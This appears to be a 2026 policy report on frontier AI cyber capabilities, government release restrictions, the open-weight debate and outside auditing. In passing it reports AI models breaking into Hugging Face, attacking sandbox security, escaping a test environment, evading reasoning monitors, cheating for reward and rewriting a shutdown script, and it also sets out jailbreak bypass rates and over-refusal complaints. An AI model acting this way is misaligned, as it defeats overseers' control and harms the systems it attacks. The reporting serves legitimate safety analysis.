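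Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had said all along that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, so to satisfy the government it was now blocking more of what it considered safe.

None of this involved checking anyone's nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to keep foreigners from using the model, and foreigners regained access along with everyone else. The known technical remedy changed the model's behavior, although the order had restricted who could use it.

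Users soon complained that Fable was too restricted again. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some found coding tasks more limited than before and were refused answers to basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to get better at distinguishing misuse from legitimate work.

The dispute also showed that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

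- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

The first of these is the marginal risk of a single jailbreak. Judging by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low. A shared scale could stop officials from treating every bypass as an emergency. But the companies drafting it sell AI models or cloud access to them, so they would benefit from a scale that rarely justifies a shutdown.

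### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

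The preview began on 26 June and covered all three versions of the model, called Sol, Terra and Luna from the strongest to the cheapest. It included around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, describe a process in which OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback.

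OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making this kind of government access process "the long-term default", arguing that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. The company accepted the arrangement as the surest way to a general release within weeks. In April Altman had mocked Anthropic for limiting Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, but OpenAI now had to start with fewer than half as many.

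OpenAI also thought the model was less dangerous than the restrictions implied. It rated Sol below "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI released all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that companies needed no permission and made their own decisions about releases.

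Formally, OpenAI had agreed to a request, while Anthropic had obeyed an order. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, so OpenAI could expect a refusal to be risky.

Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, told Fortune that the government was creating a "backdoor licensing regime" out of existing legal powers. Dean Ball said the country had an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. Ball had attacked Anthropic's hidden limits earlier the same month. His two complaints are compatible, because in both cases people lost access under rules that nobody had clearly announced to them and could not appeal.

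### What the executive order provides

President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a week before Fable's launch. It gave several agencies 60 days, until the start of August, to design a voluntary system for the most capable models, but GPT-5.6 was ready before that system was.

Under the order, agencies use classified tests to measure how good a model is at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the partners' early access comes after the government's.

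People had disagreed about how long the government's turn should last. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis of the order's text, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14.

The order also states that nothing in its section on new models authorises compulsory licensing or approval. The White House official cited this when denying that OpenAI had needed permission. However, the clause limits only what agencies can do under that section, and another passage preserves their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore act against Anthropic ten days later without breaking the order.

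Following the voluntary process does not protect a developer from such action. Developers also cannot be certain in advance whether their models will be covered, because the tests are classified and agencies share the results only "as appropriate". Secrecy makes it harder for labs to train a model specifically to pass the tests, but it also leaves them without the clear and transparent rules that Anthropic had asked for.

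### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. After more tests, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Astra was the company's first model at that level.

A model is Critical under OpenAI's framework if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal.

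Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found two unreported flaws and used them in its attack. In another exercise, run by experts, it broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

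OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts in one set of jailbreaks seeking help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers and account monitoring to catch the attempts Astra did not refuse.

The company also had to guard against the model acting on its own, since other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face in July. In a test based on that incident, researchers gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never tried.

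However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading that reasoning, and when researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway because Astra broke security rules less often than Sol in OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get access "in the coming days". At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with more Daybreak members to follow. OpenAI had warned users on 1 September that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even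 work unrelated to security.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the rollout with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. OpenAI's rollout was much closer to Anthropic's June launch of Fable and Mythos than to its April release of Mythos Preview, when Anthropic offered the public no version of the model and no date for one. OpenAI planned to keep ordinary customers waiting only a few days for Astra, which it rated more dangerous than any model it had released before, and it kept the most sensitive abilities for people it had vetted. It attributed the delay to its own safety framework, not to a request from the US government.

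## Why did open-weight models divide the industry in 2026?

On 16 July 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Independent rankings placed it close to the best closed American models. Over the next eleven days, US officials threatened Chinese labs with sanctions, a group of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia published a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic had to deny that it wanted to ban them.

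### How close Kimi K3 came

A month earlier, the strongest open-weight model had been GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai (also called Zhipu). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it on par in general ability with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

Kimi K3 came closer to the most powerful closed models. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, second on a similar index from Vals AI, and first in a contest for building web pages. Its developer, Moonshot, said it still trailed those closed models. It was far cheaper than they were.

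Kimi K3 was further behind at hacking. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it before Moonshot published the weights and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

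In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. In July, someone planning a crime could therefore choose between strong American models that would often refuse to help and Kimi K3, which was weaker but would not refuse.

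### Why officials considered restrictions

In public, the officials complained mainly about distillation, not hacking. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and "Entity List designations" were options. The Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Officials had also considered measures that could stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

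Dean Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not account for Kimi K3's performance, and Nathan Lambert also thought people overstated the effect of distillation. If they are right, punishing distillation would slow Chinese labs less than the officials hoped.

Washington's second reason was national security. *Red Lines* (2026), an American policy report published in June, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems and called such systems a serious and growing threat. Money may have been a third reason. Uren repeats an anonymous source's claim to Axios that leading American labs or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

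### The letter and its arguments

Twenty-five companies and groups published an open letter on 24 July urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the history of open-source software and then makes several arguments.

The signatories argue on economic grounds that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. This is true, but they never mention China, although the best open-weight models were Chinese. An American start-up that lost access to those models in July would have had to use a weaker American open-weight model or pay for a closed one.

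They also argue that open weights create competition among developers, cloud companies and application makers, which lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI more widely. Kimi K3's low price supports the claim about prices. But the competition lasts only while someone keeps paying to train models and give them away, and a company can stop doing so, as Meta did in April.

Their third argument, that customers gain control, had become stronger in the previous month. A business that runs its own copy of a model keeps its data and cannot lose access because a supplier changes its mind. Anthropic's customers had just lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks after a government order, which could not have happened to a customer with downloaded weights.

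The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer cannot recall them and altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that openness may be one of the best routes to safety. In their view, closed models can be breached or can fail without outsiders noticing, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Outside researchers can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it.

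July's events supported the warning about closed models, because OpenAI's own models had just broken into Hugging Face. But that doesn't make open models safer. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites security researchers who say Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, though it did not intrude on anyone else's site. The comparison with open-source software is also weak, because nobody can yet read billions of weights to find and correct a fault, as a programmer can with source code.

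The signatories' last argument concerns distillation, which they call a normal technique. They want narrow legal remedies for "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" but do not say which efforts are unlawful, so it is unclear whether the remedies would apply to a company that breaks a lab's terms of service to collect its model's answers.

### From 25 signatories to more than 230

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the letter's first list of signatories. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that these three had the leading closed models and stood to gain most from a crackdown on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. Microsoft's copy of the letter lists many more signatories, including Amazon, and by one count the total passed 230.

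OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing the letter. Its signatories asked the government for computing power, shared datasets and restraint, but didn't commit to publishing any models, and both companies kept their best ones closed. Eight of the eleven outside launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing also signed, so evidently many companies saw no contradiction between defending open weights and using a restricted model.

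Many signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out those chips, and Meta was about to publish weights again.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

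Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or severe repression. He thought a model's openness was irrelevant to this danger, because the worst case may be a model that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the army. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would behave dangerously. He thought open weights might carry more of this second risk, wherever they come from, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them.

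A ban on American businesses using Chinese weights would address neither fear, he argued, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed three other measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling and other ways round the rules. Amodei believes that China cannot build better models than America's without American chips.
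- The government should act against distillation on an industrial scale. He thinks it lets Chinese labs get more from their limited chips and come within a few months of the frontier, though not overtake it.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

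Amodei wanted to use the tests to find out whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He mentioned research on new training methods that might help. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global, which means China would have to take part. He thought it might, because a biological attack would threaten China too.

He agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and at least some of the benefits to competition. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

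### The charge of self-interest

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Palantir head Alex Karp, whose company had signed the letter, also criticised Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* observes that Anthropic was now alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depended on.

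Amodei rejected a ban, the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly, and admitted that it would shield American labs from competition. But his three proposals would help Anthropic too. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Mandatory testing would probably be harder on open models, because a company whose closed model fails can add filters around it and try again, while a developer of open weights has to build safeguards into the model itself that hold up even when users alter it.

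That difference reflects a real difference in risk, so it is not evidence of bad faith. Nvidia would lose sales in China under Amodei's first proposal. Because both sides would profit from the policies they recommend, their disagreement about attackers and defenders matters more, since outsiders can check some of those claims.

### Software: who gains from wide access?

Hugging Face provided the defenders' best example. When its staff tried to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's models, they had to submit real attack commands to closed models, whose filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so no sensitive data left the company. The model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

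Vetted access might have solved the first problem, but only if Hugging Face had been approved before the attack began. Open weights are also available to defenders who would never qualify for a vetting programme or be able to afford one.

Open-weight models reach attackers at the same time as defenders. UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. When a closed model gains a new hacking skill, defenders therefore have less time to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate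 Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities from criminals.

Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, combines the two views. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, he argued that AI had so far favoured defenders, partly because it finds so many bugs for them to fix, but that states could turn open models into very powerful weapons by training them further. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he wanted people to stop concentrating on denying attackers access.

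Organisations that can install fixes quickly have more to gain from wide access to a model that is good at finding bugs. A browser company can send a fix to most of its users within days, so it may benefit. A hospital with old machines that nobody updates gains very little, and attackers can use the same model against it.

### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's study

Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 on 14 August tested these arguments. Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Its ability to exploit flaws also improved more than Z.ai had intended, and its ExploitBench score was more than double its predecessor's. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes this increase to the model pursuing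 the rewards available in training.

Z.ai gave the model to selected security partners first and said that full access would follow in two weeks. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly delayed releasing weights on safety grounds before. Z.ai also reported benefits for defenders. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's count, the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. Developers would have very little time to repair that many flaws in the two weeks before full access.

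Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September, about a month after the weights came out. It tested how well the model builds complete attacks and how easily a user can get past its refusals. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attack-building attempts (about 12%), against 56 (about 14%) for Mythos Preview. A gap that small could be chance. Le Fil IA's AI-written summary of the study (2026) adds that a lighter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

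In the safeguards test, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious people can do, but acknowledged that it can also help defenders.

Z.ai had announced several layers of protection, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Downloaded weights don't include those systems, and versions without refusal training were already circulating online when Anthropic published the study, so the 64% to 100% range understates how easily a determined attacker could get help.

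Anthropic was judging a competitor, but CAISI had reported on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model. In June, Anthropic had expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months, but the first one that anyone could download arrived in under three.

Lambert replied on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but victims may take months to discover a break-in and may never learn which model the attacker used. Amodei also had not asked for a ban. The blogger jyn noted Anthropic's financial motive in *a year to fix security* but thought its warning was right, and wrote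 that the hardest remaining job was installing the fixes.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 separately in October. The model completed some multi-stage attacks, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it also broke its instructions in other tests. A model that cheats may score higher than its skill warrants, but its rule-breaking would be unlikely to deter a criminal from using it.

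### Biology: a different balance

The signatories of July's letter used computer security as their example of defence and did not discuss biology. Amodei thought attackers would have a strong advantage in biology. He feared that capable models might let people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines.

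Half of this argument, the claim about defence, is well supported. A vaccine has to pass trials, and then factories have to make it and nurses have to give it to each person. Giving every laboratory the same model as the attacker would not remove those steps.

The half about attack is less certain. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and that the model answered. This shows that the model didn't refuse, but not that a novice could follow the answer, find the materials and do the laboratory work. Celia Ford observed in an article listed by Transformer in February that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them.

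Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, favours open weights. In *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, he would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By July, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition.

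His test works better for biology than for software in one respect. A developer may be able to remove knowledge of dangerous germs without making the model worse for most customers. Hacking skill is harder to separate from programming skill, which many customers want, because the two tend to grow together.

### Opening weights in stages

Thinking Machines, an American lab, proposed a middle course on 31 July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It had just published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Before each release, the lab wants to ask whether the model is safe and whether the people who would have to defend against its misuse are ready.

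A lab would limit access to a powerful model at first and widen it as the evidence allowed. The early stages could include a monitored API, fine-tuning on the lab's own machines and access for vetted defenders. Defenders would use that time to repair systems and develop protections, and the lab would learn from how people used the model. It might then publish the weights. Unlike OpenAI in its staged release of GPT-2, the lab could reverse every stage except the last.

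Inkling was not at the frontier, so Thinking Machines did not need the full sequence for it. The company mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and it tested the models in three ways.

| Kind of test | What the lab or its partners examined |
|---|---|
| Internal tests | Knowledge of weapons and hacking, and ability to apply it; direct requests for harm and misuse of tools; harmful and similar-looking harmless prompts in 17 languages, with text, images and sound |
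| Outside testers | General misuse (Scale AI); conversations with vulnerable users (Handshake AI); weapons and hacking (FAR.AI); scheming and sabotage (Apollo Research) |
| Fine-tuning | The worst the models could do after someone had altered them |

The two models scored in line with other open-weight models on the internal tests. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use, which a comparison of test scores alone would miss. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

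The plan sets no dates and no fixed standard of evidence for moving to the next stage, so the lab would decide when defenders are ready. Its final step also depends on solving technical problems that remain open. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) lists 16 of them. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October that many experts favour staged release, but that no current method of making a model resist tampering withstands every attack.

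### How China balances openness and control

Chinese labs have good reasons to publish weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that publishing draws attention from investors, wins customers abroad and helps labs work around a chip shortage that makes it hard to serve many users while training the next model. The Chinese government gains influence when foreign companies build on Chinese technology, and cheap Chinese models put pressure on expensive American ones.

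President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should encourage open source and openness. He next spoke about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better protection against losing control of it. Webster concludes that Beijing wants AI to be open as well as secure and controllable, and has not decided how to balance these aims. Some observers took the speech as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk, which Webster thinks is a misreading.

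In early July, policy analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that stricter rules might be close. Later that month, there were reports that Beijing might limit exports of new open-weight models. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead Beijing to do this, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, since the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need.

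Chinese organisations have begun to write their own rules. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published version 2.0 of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which includes red lines, meaning categories of danger that developers should not let a model reach. DeepSeek drew on those categories in a policy dated 3 December, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company sorts its unreleased models into three tiers of risk, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

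DeepSeek still intends to publish weights, but ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model now needs one approval for use through DeepSeek's own service and another for download. The distinction matters because a downloaded copy runs without the provider's filters. When Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model about a week earlier, it tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of runs with the filters on and 40% without them.

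For the second approval, DeepSeek will compare each model with the strongest one available for download and with leading closed models. OpenAI made both comparisons for gpt-oss, and they have the same weaknesses here. Still, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes explicit release conditions from a lab whose R1 model helped make unrestricted release normal in 2025.

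### What Washington decided

In July the US government threatened to restrict Chinese weights, but it did not do so that summer. It moved closer to the letter's position than many critics expected. MacCarthy wrote on 13 August that the administration's voluntary safety review apparently excluded all open-weight models, both American and Chinese, and attributed this partly to the campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies.

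OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials about a month before releasing it, even though the company could switch the model off at any time. A company planning to publish a model's weights would face no such review, although it could not recall them once they were out.

MacCarthy opposes a general ban but thinks the review should cover open models. Opponents argue that testing is pointless if users can strip out the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also weaken the safeguards on closed models by fine-tuning them, and that a government can regulate the websites and cloud companies that most people need to find and run a large model. A ban on models that failed would therefore keep them away from ordinary users. It would do much less to stop a foreign intelligence service with its own chips, as MacCarthy partly concedes by calling for cooperation with China. The two governments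 had planned talks on AI safety for September.

Export controls have the same limit. The June order against Fable 5 worked because Anthropic could turn the model off. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still help after a developer loses control of its weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

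The US government does not appear to have banned Chinese open-weight models or added open models to its review by early December 2026. An American security firm could still download GLM-5.3 and immediately use it to write attacks, but it needed Anthropic's approval to use Mythos for the same work.

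## Can outside researchers check a model that is not public?

A common compromise in disputes over closed models such as Mythos is for the lab to keep the weights and let independent researchers examine the model on the lab's machines. This extends the "structured access" that Toby Shevlane proposed in 2022. Whether people accept this compromise depends mostly on how much of the model's internals the researchers can inspect and who controls what they publish.

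### What each level of access reveals

Most outside testers can only send prompts and read the answers, which auditors call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that prompts can prove that a fault exists but not that it is absent, because nobody can try every input. If a model gives dangerous help on one in 100,000 prompts of a certain kind, an auditor who tries 10,000 of them has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A service that receives a million such prompts a day would still give dangerous help about ten times daily.

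It is hard to locate a fault by prompting alone. When a chatbot refuses a request, the auditor may not know whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked it, and so cannot judge what would happen if someone bypassed the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

Fine-tuning lets an auditor look for dangerous knowledge that safety training has hidden but not removed. OpenAI ran this test on gpt-oss before publishing the weights. The test is also useful for closed models, since a thief could fine-tune stolen weights.

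With white-box access, an auditor can study a model's weights and the numbers it computes as it works. This helps the auditor find better attacks, because they can calculate how a small change to each part of a prompt would affect the answer, then use those calculations to search automatically for a prompt that breaks the safeguards. Outside researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models, whose weights they could study, and then trying them on the closed ones.

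A model's internal activity can also give evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users' politics. An auditor can train a simple program to guess from the model's internal numbers whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the program fails, the model is less likely to be tailoring its answers. The method's proponents accept that it has limits. The program may be too weak, and a capable chatbot's internal numbers will probably reflect what a user has just told it, whether or not that affects its answers.

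Auditors need a lab's documents to learn what data it used, what its own tests found and how it responded. Casper and colleagues call access to these documents outside-the-box access. With it, auditors can avoid repeating work and see whether the lab ignored a warning.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum for a useful audit. Anyone with an account can repeat it, it carries less risk of leaks, and it examines the system that people use. That last advantage has since weakened because recent models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

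### Why labs limit access

If an auditor took away a copy of the weights, thieves would have another place to steal them from. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers leaks by evaluators unlikely but possible, and says that helping more outsiders could strain a company's staff. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warned that revealing more about a model, such as its private reasoning, might make it easier to jailbreak. Anthropic says that some of its safety information would help malicious people, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Sharing usage records also raises a privacy problem, because they contain customers' conversations.

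Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study weights without taking a copy. A lab could run the auditors' programs on its own machines and return only the results, or let auditors work in a secure room on its premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Remote access is still hard to design, because some intermediate results would let a clever user reconstruct the weights. On trade secrets, they point out that labs constantly hire each other's employees, who may pass on more know-how than auditors would.

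Cost is a stronger objection, though companies also pay for financial audits because the law requires it. These objections are better reasons to supervise auditors than to keep them out. They also don't explain why evaluators so often get too little time, which probably has more to do with launch dates.

### The call for a safe harbor

Researchers who test a public chatbot without an invitation may break the company's terms of service, which commonly forbid jailbreaking, even for study. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning.

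The paper asks companies for two promises:

- **A legal safe harbor.** The company would not sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows published rules, such as leaving other people's data alone, reporting flaws promptly and keeping the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- **A technical safe harbor.** The company would try not to penalise the accounts of such researchers, and would offer an open appeal if it did. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, so that the company did not pick only friendly ones.

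The legal promise gives criminals little protection, because a court would judge afterwards what the person had done. The technical promise is harder to keep, since a company has to decide whether to suspend an account before it knows who is using it. Having universities approve researchers would help, but researchers would again need a gatekeeper's permission, though a university has less stake in the result than the company does. Neither promise lets researchers examine the model's internal workings.

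The 23 authors came mostly from American universities. More than 100 people had signed an accompanying open letter when it came out, including the journalist Julia Angwin and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to some academic safety research, though the scope remained unclear. The paper mentions no other company widening its protection, and reports that Midjourney had changed its terms to threaten account suspension or legal action. Anthropic and Meta had protections for security research but reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

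The idea has not become standard practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as a proposal, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists lost access and legal threats among the risks testers face. Longpre and colleagues say that so much of this research used Llama partly because nobody can suspend a tester from a downloaded model.

### AlphaFold 3

Biologists had a similar dispute with Google DeepMind. Its AlphaFold programs predict the shapes of proteins, and researchers had used and adapted AlphaFold 2 widely because its code and weights were public. In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind did not release the code, but scientists could use a website that allowed ten predictions a day.

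Ten researchers complained in a letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues), that the AlphaFold 3 website would not accept newly invented molecules, although predicting how such molecules bind was a central claim of the AlphaFold 3 paper. They also said that the limit of ten predictions a day was too low to check the paper's other claims. DeepMind had published an outline of the method, but turning it into a working program would take months. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it, although the journal's policies called for authors to make code available to reviewers.

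Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reported that the letter was submitted on 14 May. The letter had over 650 endorsements by 16 May, and GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* later reported more than 1,000. After about the first 500 endorsements, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs promised to release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months.

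The companies openly had a commercial reason for caution. Isomorphic uses AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs, and Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, quoting *Nature*'s news report, says the company first described the website as a balance between research access and commercial interests. The biosecurity reason is less well documented. A tool that predicts how molecules bind to proteins might help someone design a toxin as well as a drug, and *Nature*'s editor, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to cite such concerns. But *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from ASBMB, a society of biochemists, says DeepMind never gave this reason explicitly.

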